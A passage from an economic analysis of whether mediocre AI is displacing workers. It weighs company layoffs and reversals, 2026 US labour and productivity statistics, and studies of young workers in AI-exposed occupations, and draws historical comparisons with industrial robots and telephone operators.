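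The mechanism is plausible because an agent who explains in writing how she calms angry callers improves the AI system but makes her job less secure, which gives her a good reason to keep quiet. Other evidence also indicates that employees are worried. A report by Glassdoor's economist found that 81% of reviews mentioning AI were positive in 2019 but only 43% in 2026, according to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. Wei Cai of Columbia Business School links generative AI to less hiring at affected employers, and to more worry about job security and lower ratings of chief executives among their staff.

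But Ma's correlation doesn't show that employees' views affect productivity. AI may simply work better at some companies, which could cause both the higher productivity and the favourable reviews. Similarly, losing customers could cause a company's low productivity, layoffs and bitter reviews. The people who write reviews are also not a random sample of the staff.

When researchers measure productivity as sales per employee, layoffs can look better than they are, at least at first. If a company dismisses 10% of its employees and its sales stay the same for a year, its sales per employee rise by 11%, even if service is getting worse.

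Managers' optimism may fail to predict productivity because it hardly varies. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* examined what executives said about productivity on earnings calls, which companies hold with investors after publishing results. Of the statements that mentioned AI, 95% described productivity as rising, compared with 75% of those that didn't. If executives at good and bad companies are equally enthusiastic, their enthusiasm can't show which companies AI has helped.

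A more convincing study would follow teams within one company before and after a layoff that affected only some of them. If the teams that lost staff then used AI less, or used it worse, than other teams doing the same work, weak company-wide sales couldn't explain the difference.

Older research on layoffs has a similar weakness. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) cites findings that companies that lay people off in prosperous times later do worse financially than competitors that don't. But managers often see trouble coming before outsiders do, so the layoffs may be a result of the trouble and not its cause. The findings could apply to several AI layoffs in 2026. The software company Atlassian, for example, cut 10% of its staff while its cloud revenue was growing by 26%, according to Interview Query's *NBER* (2026).

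### Four companies after the cuts

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 customer-service job cuts within weeks of announcing them in July 2025. It had attributed the cuts to a new AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. It took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs weren't redundant, and let the employees keep them.

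Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week hardly justified cutting 45 agents. That is about nine calls per agent each working day. An agent in the hypothetical customer-service department answers about 200 enquiries a week, so the drop would have made about ten agents unnecessary.

Australian law helped expose the mistake. A redundancy in Australia is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, so the union could challenge the bank's claim that it no longer needed the jobs done. American employers generally face no such test, so an American bank could have let the queues grow.

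Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most famous reversal, although it brought back very few jobs. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. According to the company, the assistant handled requests in under two minutes, down from 11, and customers were as satisfied as before. Klarna also stopped hiring and let its own workforce shrink as people left. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna started hiring again so that, in his words, "there will always be a human if you want", as Clifford reports.

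The hiring began with a trial of two remote agents, who could choose their hours as Uber drivers do. In November 2025 Klarna reported that its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700, and had saved it $60 million. Its workforce had fallen from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907. Customer service costs per transaction had fallen by about 40% between early 2023 and early 2025, far more than one would expect from so-so technology. Klarna had restored customers' option of talking to a person while its workforce continued to shrink.

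Salesforce cut its support staff by 44%, and AI appears to have taken over the work. Benioff, its chief executive, said in 2025 that AI agents and human agents had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, with similar satisfaction scores. If AI handled half of the conversations, a 44% cut is about what one would expect. Salesforce also used AI to call back potential customers its salespeople had never had time to contact, so some of the gain from AI was extra output.

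In December 2025, Salesforce executives told the news site The Information that their trust in language models had declined over the previous year. They responded by relying more on fixed rules for steps that must go right every time, a software change that doesn't require more support staff.

Block, the American company behind Square and Cash App, made by far the deepest cut. In February 2026 it announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Interview Query describes this as a 40% cut, which is more accurate than Iowa PBS's figure of half the workforce. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said the company wasn't in financial trouble and that AI tools allowed much smaller teams to do the work. He also admitted that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic. Even after the cut, it was much larger than at the end of 2019, when it had fewer than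 4,000 employees.

Block expected severance and other restructuring costs of $450 million to $500 million, which is more than $100,000 for each job cut. If an average employee cost $200,000 a year, the company would recover that in about seven months, as long as it spent little on AI or new staff to do the same work. Any harm to the business could take far longer to appear, because dismissing people who would have built next year's products may not reduce a software company's sales this year.

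### Rehiring and regret

Surveys suggest that many employers think they cut too much, but most of these surveys come from companies that sell advice or recruitment. According to the consultancy Forrester, 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). Forrester also forecasts that companies will quietly reverse half of these layoffs by hiring abroad or at lower pay. Even if the forecast is right, workers whose jobs move abroad will still have lost them.

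Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money by filling vacancies, found that nearly 29% of companies that had cut staff for AI later reopened the same roles, often at salaries 20% to 35% higher. Enterprise DNA (2026), a blog by a company that sells AI training and advice, reported these figures. A company counts towards the 29% even if it reopened only one role, so the share of jobs that came back may be much lower.

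The two firms also disagree about pay. Companies may be filling simple jobs cheaply abroad while paying more at home for people who can handle the difficult cases that AI doesn't. Either way, dismissed workers may not get their jobs back.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has less commercial interest in the subject, and its figures are less dramatic. TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended* (September 2026) reports that 4% of service firms using AI in the bank's region had laid people off because of it in the previous six months. About 13% had hired more people because of AI, often to help introduce it, and 15% had hired fewer than they otherwise would have, up from 12% in 2025. More than a third were retraining staff. In August 2025, 13% of service firms had told the bank that they expected to lay people off because of AI within six months. The two figures cover different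 periods, but many of those firms seem to have changed their minds before dismissing anyone.

### Do companies correct their mistakes?

Companies that cut staff for AI may notice that the work has gotten worse and rehire, in which case mediocre AI would displace few people for long. The Commonwealth Bank did so, and Forrester expects many others to follow. But companies could also keep the savings while customers put up with worse service.

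On jobs, the evidence so far is closer to the second outcome. Even if Forrester is right, half of the layoffs will stand, and companies will reverse some of the rest by hiring in other countries. Most American office workers have no union, tribunal or legal test like those the Commonwealth Bank faced. But it's much less certain that customers are getting worse service. Klarna and Salesforce both reported that satisfaction held up, though Klarna's Siemiatkowski later admitted a loss of quality.

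A company can also correct a mistake without bringing back many jobs. In the hypothetical department, where an agent handles 10,000 enquiries a year, the company could help all 20,000 customers left without a usable answer by rehiring two of the 40 agents. At the old salary of $40,000 each, they would cost $80,000, leaving $20,000 of the company's $100,000 saving. Service would be as good as before, and 38 of the 40 jobs would still be gone.

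If the company had to pay 27.5% more, the middle of Robert Half's range, the two agents would cost $102,000 and use up the whole saving. It might then drop the AI system and rehire everyone, but only if it expected to lose customers otherwise, since a company whose customers can't leave would save more by doing nothing.

A company that cuts too many jobs can also avoid rehiring if AI improves enough to do the work. A firm that made this mistake in 2024 might have found by 2026 that a newer model was good enough. Klarna's assistant took over the work of another 153 agents after the company's first announcement. Ma doesn't expect disappointing results to stop the layoffs. In the June interview, he said that AI still cost more than people in many professions but would get cheaper, and he predicted massive layoffs within five to ten years unless managers changed their strategy.

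## What do employment statistics show so far?

AI hasn't caused job losses large enough to stand out in national employment statistics, except possibly among workers in their early twenties. Their numbers have fallen in occupations where AI can do a large share of the tasks, but economists disagree about how much of that fall is due to AI.

### Jobs and hiring in late 2026

The American unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026. The number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The shortfall of 96,000 could be chance, because a monthly change in payrolls has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Over the longer term, jobs have grown slowly.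 The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* put the year's gain at about 0.6%, and revisions in December reduced that gain by 78,000 jobs.

The unemployment rate makes the labour market look stronger than it is, because the labour force shrank by about a million people over the year. If they had all stayed and been unemployed, the rate would be 4.6%. Most of them probably left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement or emigration. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted by Rainey, calls the November report "awesomely strong" because employers want more workers than the country has. But a shortage of workers normally pushes pay up, and hourly pay rose by only 3.0% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%.

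Employers are hiring few people and laying off few. In October they hired 3.4% of the workforce, compared with about 3.9% a month in 2019, and the layoff rate was near its historic low. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) reports 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million departures of all kinds.

Office work, where AI should affect jobs first, was recovering by autumn 2026. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs since October 2025. Irwin reports that in October 2026 job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. The information industry, which includes software publishing and media, lost 33,000 jobs between August and October. But only 2.6% of graduates aged 25 and over were unemployed.

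Britain's labour market was weaker, with unemployment reaching 5.2% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 4.4% a year earlier. However, the government had raised the minimum wage and employers' payroll taxes in April 2025, which made staff more expensive regardless of AI.

### Productivity

Output per hour worked in American business grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the year to that quarter. CME Group lists growth of 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025.

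The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in March 2026 that productivity had grown by an average of 2.2% a year in the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Productivity grew no faster than that in the year when AI improved most. The average is higher than the previous cycle's 1.5%, but generative AI can't explain an improvement that began before firms used it.

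These figures measure output per hour, which, unlike total factor productivity (TFP), rises when firms buy more machines. Faster growth in output per hour would therefore not refute the mid-quality scenario.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most influential evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that Acemoglu also used.

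Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89% of its November 2022 level instead of 110%). In July 2025 the gap was 15%. Older workers saw no similar drop, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

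The 19% is not the share of young people who have lost work, because it double-counts people who switch occupations. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and becomes a care worker lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group. For every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups. By June 2026, that number had fallen by about 6, but the number in other occupations had risen by 4, so total employment of young workers was only 2% lower. Less exposed occupations may also have grown for reasons unrelated to this switching.

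Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations using Anthropic's published data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or use it to help them do the tasks themselves. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over. Where AI mainly helps, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. This is the best clue that AI is involved, since a general slump in office hiring shouldn't depend on how people use AI. It is still a correlation, and the occupations where people hand tasks over may differ in other ways.

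Base pay has hardly changed with exposure to AI, either for new recruits or for people who stayed in their jobs. The data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in some of the most exposed occupations.

### Fewer hires instead of more layoffs

Layoffs appear in the official figures at once. But if the customer-service company shrinks by not replacing agents who quit, the people affected are those it would otherwise have hired. They may take other work, stay at university or give up looking, and in each case they would not count as unemployed. In October 2026, 778,000 unemployed Americans were looking for their first job, and 3.2 million had lost a job or finished a temporary one.

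The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring. Since 2022, hiring and departures have fallen in both exposed and less exposed occupations, but hiring of young people has fallen more in the exposed ones. Departures of young workers fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in less exposed ones, whereas widespread layoffs would have increased them.

A cut in hiring reduces employment most among the young, even if employers have no preference about age. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of employees at every age from 22 to 61 and recruits only 22-year-olds. If it cuts its intake by a fifth, after four years it will have 20% fewer employees aged 22 to 25 but only 2% fewer in total. The ADP data look much like this. So the age pattern doesn't by itself point to AI, because anything that reduced hiring in exposed occupations could have caused it.

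Jobs exposed to AI usually need a degree, so their young workers start later and depend more on current hiring. This difference may explain some of the employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find the gap in occupations that don't need a degree, where the difference is smaller.

In 2025, the Harvard economists Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied online career profiles and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American companies. They counted a company as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Within six quarters, junior employment at adopters had fallen by 7.7% relative to other companies, while senior employment kept rising. Again, most of the fall came from slower hiring. However, companies that advertise for AI specialists are probably more technical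 than others, and technical companies had more pandemic hiring to undo.

In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found in 2025 that firms with workforces more exposed to AI had reduced employment by 4.5% relative to other firms, with larger cuts in junior positions.

Government records offer some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Tucker at the US Census Bureau, which found fewer young people entering exposed industries. These records cover far more employers than ADP's but don't list occupations, so a bank's programmers and cleaners are counted together. Another 2026 paper, by Hyman and colleagues at the California Policy Lab, used unemployment claims and found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, so employers there may now be adjusting through layoffs as well as hiring.

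### Studies that find no effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as accounting, customer support and software development. They surveyed the workers in late 2023 and 2024 about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to government registers of hours and earnings. They compared users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT. Users saved about 3% of their time, but hours and earnings didn't change. The results rule out average effects on either larger than about 2%.

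This is stronger evidence about cause than the ADP comparison, because it uses information on who adopted AI and draws on government records, which cover workers regardless of which payroll company their employer uses. But the data end in 2024, before AI agents became widely useful. The method also misses any effect that adopters and non-adopters share. If all Danish accounting firms had hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work, the comparison would not have detected the decline.

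The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks the share of workers in each occupation, known as the occupational mix. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the shares of the most vulnerable occupations should shrink, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with earlier periods. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the faster change had begun before AI was in wide use. Changes in employment and unemployment showed no relation to occupations' exposure to AI. A later update, described in Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, again found no unusual change in the mix. Unemployed people from exposed occupations weren't taking longer to find work either.

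In early 2026, Anthropic researchers Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI. They did find tentative signs that young people were entering exposed occupations more slowly.

These results conflict with the ADP study less than the headlines suggest, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find little effect on workers as a whole. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4% across all ages, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a steep fall in their employment barely affects the total.

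### Does the gap exist outside ADP's data?

ADP's customers are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. To see whether the gap is national, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the ADP data with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment among young workers in the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in the survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point lead, so the true national gap could have been zero.

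The two sources give similar results in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points at ADP's firms and 21.3 in the survey. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers well ahead. Some young administrators who would once have joined a bank may now work for a hospital, which would mean that banks need fewer people but these administrators still have office jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's answers may also explain some of the difference.

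The choice of exposure measure seems less important. With five other measures, including one based on conversations with Microsoft's chatbot, the fall for young workers in the most exposed group is 10% to 13%. The Yale Budget Lab also used several measures and found no relation with them, so the difference between the two studies probably has more to do with whose employment they look at.

### What else could explain it

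Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms that borrow to grow cut back on hiring. In 2026 Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argued that this may explain much of the weakness in entry-level jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that higher rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. After allowing for this sensitivity, the August paper estimates a fall of 18 percentage points in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked.

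That reply isn't conclusive, because the sensitivity measure comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. It may miss how low interest rates supported software companies. Interest rates also still matter. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the latest slowdown in hiring to high rates and inflation.

Over-hiring during the pandemic is easier to check because it was concentrated in technology. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations or technology firms. But office employers outside technology also hired a lot in 2020 and 2021, so the starting point matters. Compared with the least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, then fell by about 30, ending about 17 points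 below where it started. If firms had only been correcting the boom, the decline should have stopped in late 2022.

Some of the decline in job prospects in occupations exposed to AI began before AI could have caused it, though AI could have prolonged it. Morgan Frank and colleagues used unemployment-insurance records to show that the risk of unemployment in these occupations started rising in early 2022. They also found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered these occupations less often than earlier graduates did.

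Remote work could also explain weak junior hiring. Beginners learn from colleagues sitting nearby, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. Such a firm may also find it easier to move junior work abroad. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found in 2026 that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring shrinks a lot once they account for remote work. In the ADP data, the same adjustment shrinks the gap only from 18 points to 15. The gap also appears among bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks, few of whom can work from home. Offshoring is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may explain a large part of it in software.

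Controlling for education changes the estimate most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18-point fall shrinks to 9 and is only weakly significant. In a second sample it shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer significant. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, so there are few good comparisons. The smaller figure is closer to AI's effect if graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their studies. But if they are struggling because AI is good at what universities teach, controlling for education removes part of that effect.

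Troubles that affect a whole firm pose a similar problem. One remedy is to compare exposed and less exposed young employees at the same firm in the same month, since a bad year for the firm affects both. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used this method in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) for their headline result, a 16% relative decline in employment for the exposed group. With improved data, the method still shows a decline, but the results vary more depending on which firms are included. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

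The new headline figure of 19% is easier to understand, but it doesn't rule out trouble at particular firms as an explanation, which the old figure was meant to do. The within-firm comparison can also miss some of AI's effect. If AI leads a call-centre company to stop hiring for every job, the method attributes the whole freeze to the company rather than to AI.

### Four predictions

The mid-quality scenario predicts falling employment in exposed occupations and little gain in productivity. Other accounts of AI predict different combinations.

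| Account | Jobs in exposed occupations | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-quality AI | Fall | Hardly rises |
| AI mainly helps workers | Rise | Rises |
| AI has changed little so far | No change due to AI | No change due to AI |
| AI replaces workers and output booms | Fall | Soars |

The scenario of a productivity boom with mass displacement fits the data least well. Productivity growth is ordinary, at about 2%, and employment in occupations exposed to AI has grown when all age groups are combined.

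AI appears to have changed little so far for the workforce as a whole. Productivity is on its recent trend, and the occupations most exposed to AI have grown only slightly more slowly than the rest. Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms.

Employment of experienced workers has grown in occupations where AI complements them, and professional services were hiring again in 2026. This gives some support to the idea that AI mainly helps workers. But output per hour has not begun to grow faster than its average rate since 2019, as it should have if AI were making large numbers of experienced workers much more productive.

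The evidence on workers aged 22 to 25 fits the mid-quality scenario quite well. Their employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, most steeply where people hand tasks over to it, and productivity has not surged. But the same pattern would appear if firms had stopped hiring juniors because of high interest rates, or because they expected more from AI than it has delivered. National productivity figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because young workers in exposed occupations produce too small a share of output.

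### How large an effect could be hidden?

Much of AI's effect on productivity could go unnoticed in the statistics. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds little more than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. An effect that small would be undetectable, because productivity growth rose by a full point from 2023 to 2024 and then fell by 0.8. Even the half a point a year in their substantial scenario would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary period of strong growth. The extreme scenario, averaging more than two points a year, would be hard to miss once it was well under way.

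The limit on job losses is tighter but still loose. Employment in the most exposed group at ADP's firms grew by 2 percentage points less than average. If that group holds about a fifth of American jobs and AI caused the whole difference, there are around 600,000 fewer jobs than there would otherwise be, or 0.4% of employment. The monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate couldn't reliably detect a loss of this size in one month, because a change in employment must be about 650,000 to be statistically significant.

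Estimates for young workers vary even more. Roughly 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If 57% of them were in the two most exposed occupation groups, as in ADP's sample, and the 19% gap held nationally, about 1.4 million young people would be missing from those occupations. The much smaller gap in the Census Bureau's survey would put the number at about 150,000 by 2024. Many of these people have jobs elsewhere, so neither number measures unemployment.

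The mid-quality scenario may not imply a change this large yet. In the earlier calculation with wide use and small savings, about 3 million people have to change occupation by 2030, as AI's share of the work grows from 1.4% to 12%. If displacement rises in proportion to use, only about 350,000 people would have had to move so far, too few to show up in these statistics.

By the same reasoning, the scenario can't stay hidden indefinitely. If AI's share of the work reached 6%, the number would be about 1.5 million. A shift that large should show up in the occupational mix, unless a recession or another large change in immigration coincided with it. It would show up sooner if the United States had complete and frequent records of everyone's age, occupation and employer, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as the ideal data for this question.

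## What happens to workers displaced by technology that adds little wealth?

People who lose their jobs to a machine often earn less for many years, even where younger people soon find other work. A technology that adds little wealth creates few new jobs itself, so how quickly other work appears depends a lot on growth elsewhere in the economy.

### Robots in two countries

Industrial robots are the best-studied recent case. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. Some zones had many workers in industries that were adopting robots quickly, such as car-making, and others had few. Trouble in an American industry could lead it both to buy robots and to dismiss workers, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to isolate the effect of better technology.

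American firms added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In an area with that much exposure, the share of people in work was 0.39 percentage points lower than in an area with none, and wages were 0.77% lower. That is about six lost jobs per robot, although Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of only three people. Most of the lost demand for labour was in businesses where laid-off workers had spent their money, such as shops, construction and personal services.

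Other areas gained from cheaper goods and higher profits. After accounting for these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the country lost 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 in total, and that wages fell by 0.42%. These national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of how areas trade with each other.

The robots were better than so-so, but not by enough to help workers. They cut the cost of a task by about 30%, according to industry evidence used by Acemoglu and Restrepo. That is five times the saving in the customer-service department, but far below the 82% at which the wage bill broke even in the earlier example. In the model, the robots raised productivity by 0.33% in manufacturing and other traded industries, or less than 0.1% across the whole economy, while income from capital rose by 1.87%. By a rough calculation, owners gained about 0.6%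 of national income and workers lost about the same, so the robots mainly moved income from workers to owners.

The losses also lasted. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the effect on employment was about 40% smaller but the effect on wages was about 40% larger. Some people may have returned to work by accepting lower pay.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German areas from 1994 to 2014 but found no fall in total employment, although German industry installed far more robots per worker. For each robot, manufacturing lost an estimated 1.7 jobs and the rest of the local economy gained 2.0, mostly in services that firms buy from other firms. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a net loss of one or two jobs per robot would also fit the data.

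Differences in productivity may explain part of the contrast. Robots displaced manufacturing workers at a similar rate inside and outside the German car industry, but the new service jobs came mainly from robots in car plants. Dauth and colleagues suggest that productivity gains were especially large there, and car-makers could also sell their extra output abroad. This pattern is consistent with the idea that automation must be highly productive to create replacement jobs, but evidence from one industry in one country is weak.

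German employers also treated their existing staff differently, often moving them to other, usually better-paid tasks in the same plant and hiring fewer young people instead. The young started their careers in services, and more of them went to university. Manufacturing lost more jobs in areas with weak unions. On average, robots hardly changed what exposed workers earned, but those who stayed at their plant gained, while those who had to leave lost a lot and did not easily recover.

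### The telephone operators

Operating a telephone switchboard is closer to office work than the welding and lifting that robots do. In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for women. Over the next twenty years the company installed mechanical switches in more than half of the national network. Callers now dialled numbers themselves, so the technology moved some of the work to the customer, as self-checkout does. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, describe the switches' effect on productivity as low, which makes this the closest of the three cases to so-so technology.

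Smaller cities usually changed to mechanical telephone switching all at once, each at a different time. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 cities that changed by 1940 with about 2,600 that didn't. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% right after the change. The lost jobs were about 2% of those held by young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T hired from. But most operators didn't stay long, so the machines may have eliminated a first job for as many as 10% to 15% of some cohorts.

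Women who reached working age after the switch were just as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became typists, secretaries or waitresses, and the limited data on pay show no general fall.

The women who were operators when the machines arrived did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next, using family trees to trace those who had changed their names when they married, and compared them with similar women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in other cities. For women over 25 the gap was 12 to 14 points, which suggests that the machines ended about a third of the long careers they would have had. Displaced operators were also less likely to be working at all, and those who did work tended to have lower-paid occupations.

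Later cohorts did well even though the technology added little. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, and Feigenbaum and Gross think firms found new uses for young women who would once have joined the telephone company. Displacement seems to have outweighed the new jobs where other employers were not looking for such workers, as in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. The recovery therefore depended on demand from other employers rather than on the technology's small productivity gain.

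The country also had plenty of time to adjust. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, find that AT&T took nearly a century to automate operators' work after mechanical switching was invented in the 1880s. Each small city lost its operators abruptly, but an operator could sometimes move to an exchange that still needed her. AI software, by contrast, can reach every call centre in the country in the same year, and it affects far more than one occupation.

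### What a lost job costs

The standard estimate comes from Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan's 1993 study of Pennsylvania workers with at least six years at one employer. Several years after losing their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1980s, workers were still earning about 25% less than they would have if they had stayed. Pennsylvania's steel industry was collapsing at the time, so these losses may be unusually large. Korinek and colleagues put the usual loss at 10% to 20% for displaced workers who find a new job.

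In 2011, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used national earnings records to add up the losses over 20 years for men laid off after at least three years at a medium-sized or large firm. Those laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay, compared with 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%. These figures give less weight to later losses, discounting them at 5% a year.

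For a customer-service agent on $40,000, 1.4 years of pay is $56,000. The company in the hypothetical example saves $2,500 a year for each agent it dismisses, which is worth about $31,000 over 20 years at the same discount rate. So the agent would lose nearly twice as much as the company gained. This comparison overstates the loss for many call-centre agents, who have been in the job for less than three years and would lose less.

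Earnings losses are largest for displaced workers who change occupation. Christopher Huckfeldt found in 2022 that the losses fall mainly on those who move to a less skilled occupation. In a 2023 study, Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska attributed 45% of the average loss to technological change. New jobs in the workers' old occupation demand skills they don't have, so they take lower-paid jobs in other occupations. This pattern is probably the best guide to what AI might do, since a bookkeeper who loses a job to software will find that other firms have bought the same software.

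### Where could office workers go?

Korinek and colleagues used American survey data from 2010 to 2019 to see where unemployed people found work. Of those from sales and office jobs, 28% moved to an occupation outside cognitive work, such as construction, care or transport, compared with only 10% of managers and professionals.

The figure for professionals may be low partly because many could move but don't need to. A laid-off manager who can get another management job has little reason to become an electrician. But if AI reduced demand for many kinds of office work at once, fewer people could find a similar job, and past data can't show how many would manage a bigger change. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume in their more severe scenarios that such moves become two to four times as hard.

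The mid-quality scenario would not involve an extraordinary number of job changes. Their figures imply that about 1.4 million Americans a year already go from cognitive work through unemployment into other occupations, while about 1.1 million go the other way. In the earlier calculation with wide use and small savings, about 3 million people leave cognitive work by 2030. For that to happen, the yearly flow out of cognitive work would have to rise by about half. The labour market could probably handle that in a good year, but many of these workers would take a pay cut.

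Kinder is most worried about professionals, because the jobs that match their pay and skills may be disappearing while they search. She describes a former government aid official who earned about $200,000 and whose most realistic option is teaching for about $80,000. A laid-off semiconductor engineer in his sixties, who also earned about $200,000, now makes $30,000 to $40,000 driving for Uber. AI caused neither job loss, and these pay cuts of 60% to 85% are far larger than the measured average. They show what can happen when a whole field shrinks, as the official's did, or when a worker is close to retirement, like the engineer.

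Kinder also doubts that displaced professionals can simply learn a trade. Plumbers earn good money partly because there are few of them, since training takes years and instructors are scarce. If those limits disappeared, newcomers would push pay down. Her argument is strongest if AI erodes the value of professional work in general. Mid-quality AI would leave many professional jobs in place, so more people could stay close to their old field.

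The jobs that remain may also pay differently. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that the effect depends on whether automation removes the expert or the routine part of a job. They studied 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018 and measured the expertise in each task by how specialised the words describing it were. Software took over filing and simple arithmetic from accounting clerks and left them the difficult cases; their pay rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, software took over the tracking and pricing that had required training. Their pay fell by 13%, and their employment rose by 175% because more people could do the job.

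These figures cover occupations, so they don't show what happened to individual workers. Higher pay for the remaining accounting clerks didn't help those who had to leave. The growth of online shopping also created demand for inventory clerks, regardless of how the software changed their work.

In the customer-service department, the AI system handles password and billing questions, and the 60 remaining agents handle the angry callers. Their job is harder and they might earn more, but the least experienced of the 40 who leave may not qualify for similar jobs elsewhere. If the company instead used AI to show beginners how to calm a caller, more people could do the work and pay would tend to fall. When firms use mid-quality AI to replace staff, it seems more likely to raise the skill the remaining jobs require than to lower it, because firms can hand over only the tasks it does reliably.

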